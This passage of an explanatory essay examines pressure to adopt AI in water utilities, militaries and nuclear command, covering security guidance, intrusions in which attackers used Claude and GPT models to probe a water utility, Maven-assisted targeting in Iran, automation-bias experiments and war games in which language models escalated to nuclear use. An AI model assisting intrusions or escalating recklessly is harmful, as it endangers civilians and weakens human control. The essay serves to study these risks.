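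The agencies would limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved, and they want a way to return to ordinary automation or manual control if the AI fails. They think language models almost certainly should not make safety decisions. They also warn that operators who rely on AI may forget how to run the plant without it.

Some devices now come with AI built in and may need an internet connection to work. The agencies tell buyers to ask whether the AI can run on site and whether they can switch it off. Scott Reynolds, a former president of the International Society of Automation, argues in Food Engineering's *Control AI Access in the OT Environment* that a plant which follows the industry's main security standards has little to fear from built-in AI, because those standards block every connection the owner has not explicitly allowed. He is probably right about well-run plants,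 but his argument is less reassuring where owners can't say whether their AI sends commands.

In October 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA) published guidance mainly for military networks, other national security systems and defence companies. According to ExecutiveGov, it recommends zero trust, an approach that assumes an attacker may already be inside the network and keeps verifying every user, device and message. At the pumping station, the controller would accept setpoints only from a sender that had proved its identity. It would reject a setpoint altered in transit, provided the proof covered the message as well as the sender. Zero trust would not help if the attacker had fooled the AI, because the false setpoint would come from a genuine sender.

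All of the December guidance is voluntary, and a town's water company may have nobody with the time to read it.

### Stricter rules for nuclear plants

Nuclear regulators leave owners much less choice. American design criteria from 1971 require a reactor's protection system, which shuts it down in an emergency, to be separate enough from the ordinary controls that it still works if any part of those controls fails. Regulators wrote the rule to guard against faulty equipment, but the separation also helps against hackers.

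A 2003 incident at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio showed why computers needed rules as well. The Slammer worm, a program that spread by itself across the internet, got in through a contractor's connection that bypassed the plant's firewall. It disabled a display of safety readings for nearly five hours. The reactor was already shut down for repairs, and the older analogue instruments kept working.

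Since 2009 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has required plants to protect the digital systems they use for safety, security and emergencies. Its guidance describes a layered network with safety systems in the most protected layer. Data can flow out of that layer but not into it. Owners may propose another method, but they must convince the regulator that it is good enough.

Under these rules, an AI model could still study readings from the reactor's pumps and tell engineers which pump to inspect. It could not send a setpoint to the safety systems, even if doing so would save money. A water company could copy this arrangement voluntarily, but the hardware and engineers, which are a small part of a nuclear plant's budget, would take up much of a small town's.

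### Planning to run alone

In May 2026 CISA launched the CI Fortify programme and asked operators of water, energy, transport and communications to prepare for a crisis in which they can't trust the internet, telephone networks or their own suppliers. Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Urges Critical Infrastructure Providers to Make Plans to Remain Operational* describes two goals for operators. The first is to be able to cut their control systems off from business networks and outside companies and keep essential services going for weeks or months. The second is to be able to replace damaged equipment or switch to manual operation if isolation fails.

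WaterISAC's *CISA, Partners Publish OT Isolation Guidance*, a practical follow-up guide from July, advises water utilities to map every connection into their control systems, including those that suppliers use, and to remove any dependence on the office network that would make isolation fail. For example, a controller may get the time from an office computer. The guide also advises utilities to test their isolation plan and keep a paper copy.

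Few plants seem ready to run for long without their central control systems. *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that in SANS's general survey of 696 practitioners, only 15 per cent said their critical processes could run safely by hand for more than 48 hours without the central system, and 40 per cent didn't know. In a smaller sample of security chiefs, all expected their plants to keep running if attackers took over the office network, but only 14 per cent reported routine technical tests.

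The 48-hour figure understates how prepared plants are for isolation, because a plant that has cut its outside links can still use its own automation. Dependence on suppliers may be the bigger obstacle. Of the respondents, 58 per cent expected their plants to be down within a year if their main automation supplier disappeared.

A cloud AI that chooses setpoints adds to that dependence. When the pumping station disconnects, its controller can hold the last setpoint, but demand for water changes through the day, so someone has to choose the next one. This becomes harder if the AI has done the job for five years and the operators who knew how have retired.

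Duncan Greatwood, who runs the security company Xage, warned that disconnecting a system doesn't remove an attacker who is already inside it. His company sells the internal controls he recommends, but Stuxnet showed that his point is sound.

### Intrusions in 2025 and 2026

Attackers used AI to look for a way into the control systems of a water utility serving the Monterrey area of Mexico. WaterWorld's *Cyberattackers used AI to map pathways into water utility OT systems* summarises the investigation by the security firms Dragos and Gambit Security. The attackers had already broken into the utility's office network as part of a wider campaign against Mexican government bodies. They used Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models to explore networks, attack passwords and write tools, including a 17,000-line program. Claude identified a gateway connected to the water equipment as a promising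 target without the attackers pointing to it. Dragos found no evidence that they got through, and no new methods of attacking industrial equipment, because AI had mainly made known methods faster.

Other intruders had more success. In late July 2026, suspected Iranian attackers disrupted water utilities in more than 30 Minnesota communities by attacking controllers, according to Smart Industry's *U.S. agencies report cybercriminals used AI-generated code to crack Siemens PLCs*. Drives & Controls (2026) reports attacks on water utilities in at least seven states.

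In August, American agencies warned in the NSA's *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026) that attackers were using AI to write scripts targeting a common family of Siemens controllers. The attackers searched the internet for exposed controllers with outdated software or default passwords. Their scripts, disguised as monitoring tools, could read and change a controller's memory. The agencies think the attackers were mostly exploring and practising for later disruption. The agencies did not name a culprit, but TechInformed notes that an advisory in April blamed Iranian-affiliated attackers for similar activity against other makes of controller.

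In December 2025, attackers damaged control equipment at more than 30 Polish wind and solar farms. Grid operators lost contact with the farms, which kept generating power. Earlier that year, intruders broke into an American utility through its software for managing staff phones, then used stolen logins to move around its network. Help Net Security's *OT teams are losing the time advantage against industrial threat actors* (2026) reports that investigators could not tell whether the intruders had moved towards the control systems, because the neighbouring networks had too few records.

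AI helped the attackers in Mexico and in the Siemens case, but none of these accounts describes attackers getting in through AI inside a plant. The known weaknesses were older ones, such as exposed controllers, default passwords and stolen logins. A plant with no AI would have been just as vulnerable to them.

That is only partly reassuring, because attacks with physical consequences are rare. The security company Waterfall counted 57 worldwide in 2025, according to TechTarget's *OT attacks shift from recon to physical control, raising stakes*. If a tenth of all plants had AI that could send commands, and the AI didn't change their risk, about six of those attacks would have hit such plants. A few well-documented intrusions can't show whether the AI makes a plant more or less likely to be successfully attacked. Attackers may also have had little reason to learn how to subvert a plant's AI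 while default passwords still worked.

### Why operators adopt AI

CISA and its partners list the benefits of AI for infrastructure owners as efficiency, productivity, better decisions, lower costs and happier customers, none of which depends on having a foreign rival.

Staff shortages are another motive. Infosecurity Magazine reports that in SANS's general survey, 33 per cent of organisations were deploying AI, or automation without AI, to make up for a possible lack of staff, and 68 per cent said that losing one or two key people would delay or seriously endanger their response to an incident. The most common investment was in detecting threats and faults, which needs much less access than running a process.

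Makers of control systems now also build AI into their products, so a company that replaces a worn-out system may get AI without asking for it. Food Engineering also describes employees who use ChatGPT on their own initiative to try to improve a control system's performance, which can send plant data to an outside company without the owner's knowledge.

Competition with intruders, some of whom work for states, does push operators towards AI. The chief executive of Nozomi Networks, which sells AI for industrial security, argues that defenders need AI to keep pace with attackers who have it. This Red Queen dynamic explains why a utility might buy AI to monitor its network, but hardly explains why it would let AI set the pressure in its water mains.

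An operator can also take too much risk even without a rival, because its customers bear most of the harm. Suppose an AI system saves a water company £200,000 a year but adds one percentage point to the yearly chance of a serious outage, which would cost the company £5 million and its customers £40 million. The system adds £50,000 a year to the company's expected losses, so the company gains by adopting it. The added expected loss to the company and its customers together is £450,000 a year, more than twice the saving. Liability or regulation could correct this without an agreement between states.

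Rivalry between states could still affect operators through government policy. In its AI action plan of July 2025, the White House presented AI as a race for global dominance. It called for a "try-first" culture across American industry and encouraged infrastructure owners to defend themselves with AI, but it also asked for secure designs wherever safety is at stake. In September 2025 the Chinese government set a goal of having at least five specialised AI models in extensive use across power grids, power generation, coal, oil and gas by 2027.

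China's goal may affect operators more than the White House's plan does, because state-owned companies run nearly all of China's grid and their managers answer to the government that set the goal, while a town council in Minnesota can ignore the White House. The goal is only weak evidence that China is adding AI to its grid out of fear of the United States, since a government might want AI there simply to waste less electricity.

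Fear of a rival has also led governments to ask for less connected infrastructure. SecurityWeek's *CISA Launches ‘CI Fortify’ to Prepare Critical Infrastructure for Geopolitical Cyber Conflict* reports CISA's warning that foreign states have already broken into vital systems so that they can cripple them in a conflict. An American utility that followed both the action plan and CI Fortify would try AI widely while keeping enough trained staff to run its pumps without it, and keeping those staff would reduce the savings it had hoped for.

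## Handing decisions to machines when time is short

Armed forces sometimes have seconds to decide whether to trust their AI, whereas a utility usually has hours. A government that fears a faster rival may be reluctant to wait for a person to decide.

Suppose an army takes 60 minutes to find a target, 5 for an officer to review it and 5 to fire. The review takes 7 per cent of the total, so removing it would save little time. AI then cuts the search to 2 minutes and the firing to 1. The officer still needs 5 minutes, which is now more than 60 per cent of the total. A rival that skips the review can fire in 3 minutes rather than 8.

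The army can respond by reducing the officer's role:

| Person's role | What happens if the person does nothing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Decides | The weapon doesn't fire | An officer approves each air strike |
| Can veto | The weapon fires | A ship's gun shoots at incoming missiles unless a sailor stops it |
| Supervises | The weapon fires, and the person may find out afterwards | An operator sends drones into an area with rules about what to attack |

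Military writers often describe a person who decides as "in the loop" and a person with a veto as "on the loop". An army can reduce human control without changing any rule. If an officer has to approve 60 strikes in an hour and each needs five minutes of checking, the officer can properly check only 12 and must take the other 48 on trust. A ten-second window to veto a strike is similarly useless to someone who needs thirty seconds to understand the screen.

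### Where speed matters

Missile defence is the clearest case for automation. A missile skimming the sea at 700 metres a second may appear over the horizon only 25 kilometres from a ship, which leaves about 36 seconds before impact. For decades, navies have had guns that can fire at such missiles automatically.

Automatic defences also cause accidents. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes these as the result of a series of human and machine failures that began with an error in an automated aid, in an organisation that favoured the automatic settings.

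People can also be wrong to overrule a machine. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification.

Speed also matters in cyber defence, where an intruder's software can spread faster than staff can read an alert. A program that disconnects an infected computer within a second may stop the attack, and if the program is wrong, someone can reconnect it. Defence against drone swarms is a harder case for automation, because mistakes can kill people. But if 100 drones attack at once and an operator needs ten seconds to judge each one, judging them all takes almost 17 minutes.

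Speed matters much less when the target is a building that has stood in the same place for ten years, or when the decision is whether to start a war. The case for automation depends on how much harm an hour's delay would do and whether anyone could undo a mistake. A strike on such a building can often wait, and nobody can undo it.

### AI-assisted targeting in Gaza

The most disputed early case is Israel's use of the decision-support system Lavender in Gaza. In April 2024 the magazine +972 reported, citing Israeli intelligence officers, that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants. The officers said the army knew the system was wrong about 10 per cent of the time. If both figures were right, Lavender wrongly marked about 3,700 people. The officers also said that reviewers sometimes spent about 20 seconds on a name before authorising a strike.

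The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants and called Lavender a database for cross-checking intelligence. Kahn and colleagues think the claim that reviews lasted seconds was probably wrong, and attribute the strikes to the level of confidence commanders chose to accept. Outsiders cannot settle the question without the army's records. In both accounts, people set the standard of proof, and software let them apply it to far more names than analysts could have studied by hand.

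### What Maven did in the war with Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces relied on the Maven Smart System, a Palantir product that grew out of Project Maven. Klare (2026) explains in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that Maven combined radar signals, satellite and drone pictures, intercepted communications and other data into one view of the battlefield. It also suggested which unit should attack a target and with which weapons.

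Anthropic's Claude had been part of the system since late 2024. Commanders could ask for a list of targets such as radar stations, ranked by importance. After an attack, the system could read the damage reports and produce a new list within minutes. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) reports that the system also drafted legal justifications for strikes. Officials maintained that people made the final decisions.

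American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds on average. The White House counted more than 13,000 in the first 38 days. These are the government's own figures, and they don't show how many targets American forces would have hit without Maven. Some evidence suggests that Maven reduces the staff needed for targeting. Kahn and colleagues report that before 2026 an army corps using Maven needed only 20 people to match the performance of a targeting cell that had over 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war.

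Even with a thousand strikes in a day, people may still have checked the targets. If each strike needed half an hour of review, 21 people working around the clock could do it, and planners had prepared many of the targets long before the war.

According to Pentagon figures that Bloomberg published in 2024 and Air Force Times repeats, Maven correctly identified objects about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, its accuracy fell below 30 per cent. The figures are old, and they measure how well Maven recognised objects, not whether its users attacked the right places.

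It is doubtful that the tempo helped to win the war. According to O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), the American commander told Washington in July that his forces had mostly exhausted their target list, yet Iran was still attacking in late November. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory.

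### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab. Counts of the dead range from just over 150 to more than 170, most of them children. The school's land had once belonged to a Revolutionary Guard compound, but walls had separated the two for about a decade.

The Pentagon had not published its investigation by 26 November. Most of what outsiders know about its findings comes from unnamed officials who spoke to Bloomberg. According to their account, which The New Indian Express relays in *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, an analyst noticed the changes at the site in 2019 but recorded them in a system with no connection to the main targeting database. That database still listed the site as military.

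According to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, officials said that some staff expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, and that the order for an overwhelming first assault left less time to finalise targets. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the data and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. *كيف قُصفت مدرسة في إيران؟*, an Arabic report by the Israeli broadcaster i24NEWS, relays a finding that cuts had reduced Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm from ten people to one.

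Early reporting blamed people for the school strike in Iran. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former officials who said the compound was probably on a list that staff had compiled over decades. They thought AI might have prevented the strike, because software can compare old and new satellite pictures, and even an internet search would have found the school.

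These accounts are compatible. People made the original error, and others may have missed it because they trusted a machine to catch it. None of the reporting establishes that AI chose the school. It is also unclear whether anyone carried out target vetting, an optional check of the underlying intelligence. The Decoder cites a former senior intelligence official who thought it unthinkable to skip this check on the first day of a campaign.

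A surprise attack on many sites at once has military value because enemy aircraft and commanders can move after the first bombs fall. If officials are right about the compressed schedule, commanders applied a deadline that made sense for mobile targets to a fixed building, where the strike could have waited.

### Automation bias in experiments

Automation bias means accepting a machine's output without enough checking. Its opposite, algorithm aversion, means rejecting good advice because it comes from a machine. Horowitz and Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries for both.

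Participants had to use the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it was friendly or hostile. After five practice rounds, they judged ten aircraft, with 7 or 10 seconds for each and some features hidden. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right.

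People changed their answers 23 per cent of the time overall. When the advice came from an AI, the estimated rate was 20 per cent for those who knew least about AI, 25 per cent for those who knew somewhat more and 16 per cent for those who knew most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret the higher rate in the middle group as overconfidence among people with a little knowledge. Harder rounds, with less time and more hidden features, raised the rate by about 3.5 percentage points, but the experiment did not separate the effects of the two changes.

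In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US military academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public from the earlier survey who were no older than 25 and had attended university. Cadets changed 14 per cent of their answers and the public 23 per cent, according to the paper's summary tables, but its discussion gives rates of 6.5 and 11.6 per cent. In both sets of figures, the cadets' rate was roughly 60 per cent of the public's.

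The cadets also paid more attention to how well tested the adviser was. They changed 8.5 per cent of their answers when they heard that it had been extensively tested, and 4.6 per cent when they heard that it was still being tested. The public hardly distinguished between the two. Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets' trust was better calibrated, and suggest that military education may be the reason.

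Another explanation is that the cadets were better at the task. They got 77 per cent of the practice rounds right, while the public got 52 per cent, little better than chance, and so had good reason to take advice. The two surveys were also three years apart, and the cadets were answering questions for course credit, so their answers may not show how officers would behave under fire.

More accurate machines may not solve the problem. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera (2016), which found that people made more automation errors with a consistently very accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. Suppose a system makes 100 mistakes in 1,000 recommendations and an alert reviewer catches 90, so 10 get through. If a better system makes only 20 mistakes but the reviewer relaxes and catches 8, 12 get through.

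### Language models in simulated crises

Armed forces are also interested in language models that could analyse a crisis and propose a response. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers against each other in 21 games, with 329 turns in total.

In each turn, a model first assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's move. It then announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from what it had announced. Both sides acted at the same time, with options ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. To represent accidents, the simulation occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more violent one, and only the side that had the accident knew about it.

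Each model played 14 times, counting both sides of its game against itself. Payne's percentages correspond to these numbers of games:

| Highest thresholds crossed | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear alerts or threats | 14 | 14 | 13 |
| Use of tactical nuclear weapons | 12 | 11 | 9 |
| Threat of a strategic nuclear strike | 9 | 4 | 5 |
| All-out nuclear war | 0 | 1 | 2 |

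Simulated accidents led to both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars, though it had already chosen extreme actions. The thresholds lie on a single scale, so a model that went straight to threatening a strategic strike may also count as having crossed the tactical threshold. No model made a concession, even when it was losing.

GPT-5.2 crossed the tactical threshold in one of six games without a deadline and in all eight games with one. The deadlines left the model fewer turns in which to avoid defeat, so gambling made more sense, but they did not reduce its time to think. The result therefore doesn't show that time pressure makes machines reckless. Payne also notes that the deadlines were part of particular scenarios, so he could not fully separate their effect from that of the story.

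Other studies suggest that such behaviour depends heavily on the model. In 2025 Payne and Baptiste Alloui-Cros analysed nearly 32,000 decisions in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Google's model exploited cooperative opponents, while OpenAI's kept cooperating even when this was disastrous. The same year, Benjamin Jensen and colleagues at the Center for Strategic and International Studies tested seven models on foreign-policy scenarios and found that some recommended escalation much more readily than others. Payne cites a 2024 comparison by Lamparth and colleagues in which models were more aggressive than national security experts in an imaginary crisis between the United States and China.

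No simulation can show what a model would do in a real crisis, or what a president would do with its advice. A war game has no real consequences, and its instructions to the model may resemble thrillers and strategy games more than government papers. Payne's games also let models make the whole decision, whereas a government would more likely use one as an adviser. His tournament had no human players for comparison, and 21 games are too few to measure how often a rare event happens. The results are more useful as a warning against assuming that a model that is polite in conversation will be cautious in a war.

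### Always and never

Nuclear weapons must always work when a legitimate leader orders their use, and never otherwise. The political scientist Peter Feaver called this the always/never dilemma, because measures that help with one requirement tend to harm the other.

Suppose two officers control a missile. Each has a 5 per cent chance of failing to carry out a valid order and a 1 in 10,000 chance of trying to launch without one. If both have to act, the missile fails to launch on a valid order almost 10 per cent of the time, but an unauthorised launch has odds of only 1 in 100 million. If either can launch alone, a valid order fails only once in 400 times, but the odds of an unauthorised launch rise to about 1 in 5,000. (This assumes that the officers' failures are independent, which may not be true if both see the same false alarm.)

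An enemy can make the dilemma worse by killing the leader or cutting communications before an order goes out. President Eisenhower's answer favoured "always": in 1957 he secretly approved delegating authority to senior commanders, and detailed instructions followed in 1959. Daniel Ellsberg, a nuclear planner at the time, later wrote that the Pacific commander had passed similar authority further down. In 1962 President Kennedy ordered electronic locks for American nuclear weapons in Europe, which pushed the balance back towards "never".

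The Soviet Union's answer was Perimeter, which entered service in the mid-1980s. The journalist David Hoffman reconstructed its operation in *The Dead Hand* (2009), partly from the account of Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who had worked on it. It involved several steps:

1. In a crisis, Soviet leaders could switch the system on.
2. Sensors looked for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil.
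3. The system checked whether it could still contact the military leadership.
4. If there had been explosions and contact was lost, authority passed to a few officers in a deep bunker.
5. The officers could launch special rockets, which would broadcast launch orders to the surviving missiles.

Rendall and colleagues call this "dead hand" a precedent for automating launch decisions. In Hoffman's account, Soviet designers considered a version without people but rejected it, so the system they built is a better precedent for automating most of the steps and leaving the last one to a person. It is uncertain how freely the officers in the bunker could have refused.

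Yarynich argued that Perimeter made war by mistake less likely. A leader who feared losing the ability to retaliate might launch on an ambiguous radar warning. With Perimeter on, the leader could wait to see whether bombs fell. An automatic system can therefore give people more time, but once switched on, it might mistake an accident or an earthquake for an attack.

### Why weaker states may be most tempted

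Rendall and colleagues suggest that automated nuclear decisions might appeal to weaker states that are falling further behind. If a surprise attack destroyed 95 per cent of a country's missiles, a country with 400 would have 20 left, enough to deter most attackers, while a country with 20 would have one, which missile defences might stop. The country with the smaller arsenal therefore has more reason to launch on warning, and better surveillance by its rival, perhaps using AI to find mobile launchers, would increase the pressure to do so.

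North Korea's 2022 nuclear law provides for a strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers its command system. The law does not specify that a machine would make the decision, and the wording may refer to officers acting on orders given in advance. Either way, its purpose is to convince enemies that killing the leader would not prevent retaliation.

A state can also reduce the time pressure by making its weapons hard to destroy. Britain keeps a nuclear-armed submarine at sea, carrying a handwritten letter from the prime minister that tells the captain what to do if the government no longer exists. This means no one has to decide within minutes or leave the decision to a computer. But submarines are expensive, and this approach would be less effective if AI made them easy to find.

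### AI around nuclear decisions

No government is known to have given AI authority to launch nuclear weapons. The more immediate uses of AI come before a decision, such as sorting data from warning satellites, defending communications and preparing options. In 2024 the head of US Strategic Command, General Anthony Cotton, said that AI would improve nuclear decision-making but should never make the decisions.

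A person can make the final decision and still depend on a machine for the facts. In 1979 a training program made American warning screens show a Soviet missile attack. In 1983 a new Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false, partly because he expected a real attack to involve many more missiles.

AI may be particularly unreliable at detecting a nuclear missile attack because it learns from examples, and nobody has recorded a real one. Because an attack is so unlikely on any given day, even an excellent detector would give mostly false alarms. Suppose the chance of a real attack on an ordinary day is one in a million, and a detector that never misses an attack gives a false alarm one day in 10,000. Only about 1 per cent of its alarms would be real.

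In a severe crisis, officials might put the daily chance of attack at one in a thousand. They would then estimate that the same alarm had about a 91 per cent chance of being right, so they would be far more likely to believe a false one. An adversary who had poisoned the system's data could deliberately trigger a false alarm.

### The pledges and their gaps

In 2022 the United States promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. Britain and France similarly committed to human control and involvement. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

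The difference in wording matters because "informing" a decision covers at least some warning and intelligence systems, while the American-Chinese statement mentions only the decision. A state could let AI interpret radar data, recommend a strike and prepare the order, and still comply with that statement if a person had ten seconds to approve it. The broader wording still lets each government decide which actions are "critical".

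These statements are not treaties, and compliance is hard to verify because officials can show an inspector a launch key but not how software processes the data behind a launch decision. Russia did not join the 2022 or 2024 statements. An early version of an American-led declaration on military AI also included the nuclear commitment, but the final version of November 2023 dropped it. Kahn and colleagues note that nearly 60 countries had endorsed that declaration by October 2024. Its recommendations include training staff to reduce automation bias.

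The pledges still have some value, because they are easy to keep while leaders have enough time to decide, and they give officials a reason to object if someone proposes a fully automatic system. Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear power would keep to such a limit.

### Whether AI could give people more time

Faster analysis can leave more time for judgement. If a missile takes 30 minutes to arrive and officers need 10 to confirm the attack, cutting confirmation to 4 minutes gives a president 6 more minutes to decide. AI could also help by reducing false alarms. In the example of the ordinary day, a tenfold reduction would raise the share of alarms that are real from 1 per cent to 9 per cent. Rendall and colleagues add that very capable AI might be less prone to the emotions and mental shortcuts that distort human decisions.

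The *Vincennes* case supports this argument, since the crew had better information than it used. The Minab strike also supports it, if software could have spotted the new walls. After the strike became public, Palantir built tools that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that reviewers may have missed, according to a source in a Bloomberg report cited by Hindustan Times. No public evidence yet shows how well these tools work.

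But an army can use the time AI saves to prepare more targets instead of checking them. Suppose 100 analysts each take two hours to prepare a target, so they can prepare 1,200 in 24 hours. If AI cuts the preparation to ten minutes, they could prepare the same 1,200 and spend an hour and fifty minutes checking each one. They could also prepare 14,400 and check none of them. Their commander decides which they do, and a commander who fears a faster enemy will find it hard to choose fewer targets.

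i24NEWS reported that Maven cut the time needed to prepare targets in Iran from hours to minutes, while the government demanded more than 1,000 strikes in a day. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk was that nobody would check the results afterwards, whether a person or a machine had made the decision. He added that armed forces rarely ask for AI tools with features to protect civilians, so they don't get them.

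## What slows or reverses the pressure

States have a selfish reason for caution about military AI, whatever their rivals do. Their armed forces may seldom ask for features that protect civilians, but they want equipment that works, and they can't rely on equipment that an enemy can interfere with. Russian jamming made most Excalibur shells miss in Ukraine, so poor security meant poor performance. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* points out that commanders want systems they can trust and control, and that designers often accept extra weight or size to make military equipment sturdier.

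### When armed forces turn a system down

In 1985 the US defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, cancelled the Sergeant York, a radar-guided anti-aircraft gun, after the army had spent about $1.8 billion on it. The Soviet helicopters it was meant to shoot down were as dangerous as ever, but realistic tests had shown that the gun missed its targets and added little to existing defences.

Armed forces have also rejected systems because of weak security. In August 2017 the US Army ordered its units to stop using drones made by the Chinese company DJI, citing cyber-security weaknesses. In September 2023 the US Space Force barred its staff from using web-based AI chatbots on government systems without approval, because of worries about data security. These cases don't show that armed forces would be as cautious in a desperate war. The US Army had other drones and wasn't fighting for its country's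 survival. Ukraine's army used DJI drones in large numbers after 2022, although DJI's tracking equipment could reveal a pilot's position to Russian troops.

Self-interest slowed the V-22 Osprey programme only after fatal crashes. According to Scharre, managers under schedule pressure ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow problem in the aircraft, which takes off like a helicopter and flies like a plane. The problem later caused a crash that killed 19 people in April 2000. After another fatal crash that December, the Pentagon grounded the Osprey and had it redesigned, and the Marines first took it to war in 2007. The programme manager blamed the missing tests on a funding deadline, not a foreign rival.

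Armed forces also tolerate more accidents than most employers. Scharre counts more than 5,000 American service members killed in accidents unrelated to war between 2006 and 2020, nearly a third of all deaths in the forces. He mentions the navy's submarine service as an exception. After the *Thresher* sank in 1963 with 129 people aboard, the navy introduced strict checks on every part that keeps water out, and it has never lost a submarine that passed them.

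Self-interest therefore gives states a strong reason to prevent failures that commanders can see, but a much weaker reason to guard against a spy who copies files and leaves everything working.

### Armed forces that adopt too late

Many people who want faster adoption think armed forces' usual mistake is to move too slowly. In February 2005 US Marines in Iraq made an urgent request for about 1,200 vehicles built to withstand mines. The Pentagon made such vehicles a top priority only in 2007, and in the meantime roadside bombs killed many soldiers in weaker ones. The harm done by the delay is hard to measure, though. The economists Chris Rohlfs and Ryan Sullivan later found that the new vehicles saved no more lives than armoured Humvees, which were far cheaper.

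Delay can weaken computer security too. In 2015 the US Navy paid Microsoft about $9 million to keep fixing flaws in Windows XP, a 2001 operating system that the Navy still used on thousands of machines. But old equipment is sometimes harder to attack. Until 2019 the American nuclear forces used eight-inch floppy disks in a system for sending orders, and an officer in charge of it said nobody could hack it because it had no internet address.

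Whether testing is worth the delay depends on how long a system will stay in use. Suppose a program would stop two break-ins a month but has a flaw that would cause one a month. If an army installs it at once and never finds the flaw, it prevents a net one break-in a month. If it first spends six months finding and fixing the flaw, it prevents none in that time and two a month afterwards. After a year, both choices have prevented twelve break-ins, and from then on waiting is better. The review is therefore clearly worth it for a network tool that will last ten years, but not for drone software that the enemy will defeat within weeks.

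Slow institutions do not necessarily test weapons thoroughly. The F-35 fighter took 25 years from first idea to first operational deployment, but the Pentagon started production before the first test flight. Scharre concludes that a slow bureaucracy does not prevent militaries from fielding weapons too early, because it can be slow at most stages and still skip essential testing. Slowness is also a poor safeguard because it delays repairs as well as new weapons.

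### Safer designs

Engineers can make adoption less harmful without slowing it. In the two-state game with a breach loss of 2, both states adopt and each ends up at −2. If isolated copies of models and strict limits on permissions cut the loss to 0.5, both still adopt, but each ends up at −0.5. The benefit shrinks if the states respond by choosing riskier systems.

Manual fallbacks limit the damage when a system fails. The US Naval Academy dropped lessons in navigating by the stars in the late 1990s and brought them back in 2015, partly because an enemy might jam or hack satellite navigation. Those lessons take only a few hours. It is much harder for an army to return to manual targeting after a system such as Maven has replaced most of its targeting staff, because those people have gone elsewhere.

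Financial exchanges have automatic circuit breakers that halt trading when prices move too fast, which can happen when trading programs react to one another in milliseconds. Scharre notes that markets have a regulator who can impose such a pause on everyone. If an army halts its own software during a battle, the enemy does not have to stop.

### Locks on nuclear weapons

A permissive action link is a lock that prevents people from arming a nuclear weapon without the right code. It is a useful precedent because the United States adopted it even though many officers expected it to slow them down.

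In December 1960, members of a congressional committee toured NATO bases in Europe with Harold Agnew, a physicist from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. They saw allied aircraft loaded with American nuclear bombs and ready for take-off. In at least one case, a single young American sentry was there to stop an unauthorised flight. Agnew took the problem to engineers at Sandia, another weapons laboratory, who developed an electromechanical lock. In 1962, President Kennedy ordered locks of this kind for the weapons in Europe.

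Commanders worried that a lock on a nuclear weapon might jam, or that the code might not arrive when they had only minutes to act. Strategic Air Command, which ran the long-range bombers and missiles, resisted locks for years, and its weapons got them mostly in the 1970s. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, claimed that the command had set the launch codes for its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros so that nobody would have to wait for them. The air force denied this. The navy did not put such locks on its submarines' missiles, because orders might not reach a submarine and a rogue launch would need the help of many of its crew. It accepted a form of outside control only in the late 1990s, when captains began to need a code from shore to open the safe that held a launch key.

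The resistance gave way because outsiders saw the danger for themselves, engineers showed them a working device, and a president gave an order. Supporters also had an argument that appealed to soldiers. Although the lock restricted commanders in some ways, it let them send weapons closer to the front in a crisis, because a thief or a rebellious ally could not use them.

Kennedy ordered locks on American nuclear weapons without waiting for a Soviet promise. American officials publicised the locks, partly because they hoped Soviet engineers would copy them.

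The comparison with AI is limited because locks on nuclear weapons did not slow anyone's daily work. Nobody had used those weapons in war since 1945, whereas an AI agent may act thousands of times a day. Locks would cause the least delay on an agent's rare and drastic actions, such as shutting down a network or launching a weapon.

### What inspectors could check

Some measures that slow the arms race require a rival's cooperation, and the rival has to be able to check that they are in place. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear forces banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* contrasts this with AI, for which no measurement yet shows in advance whether a system will behave harmfully. Researchers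 can examine parts of a model's inner workings, but not well enough to settle a dispute between experts.

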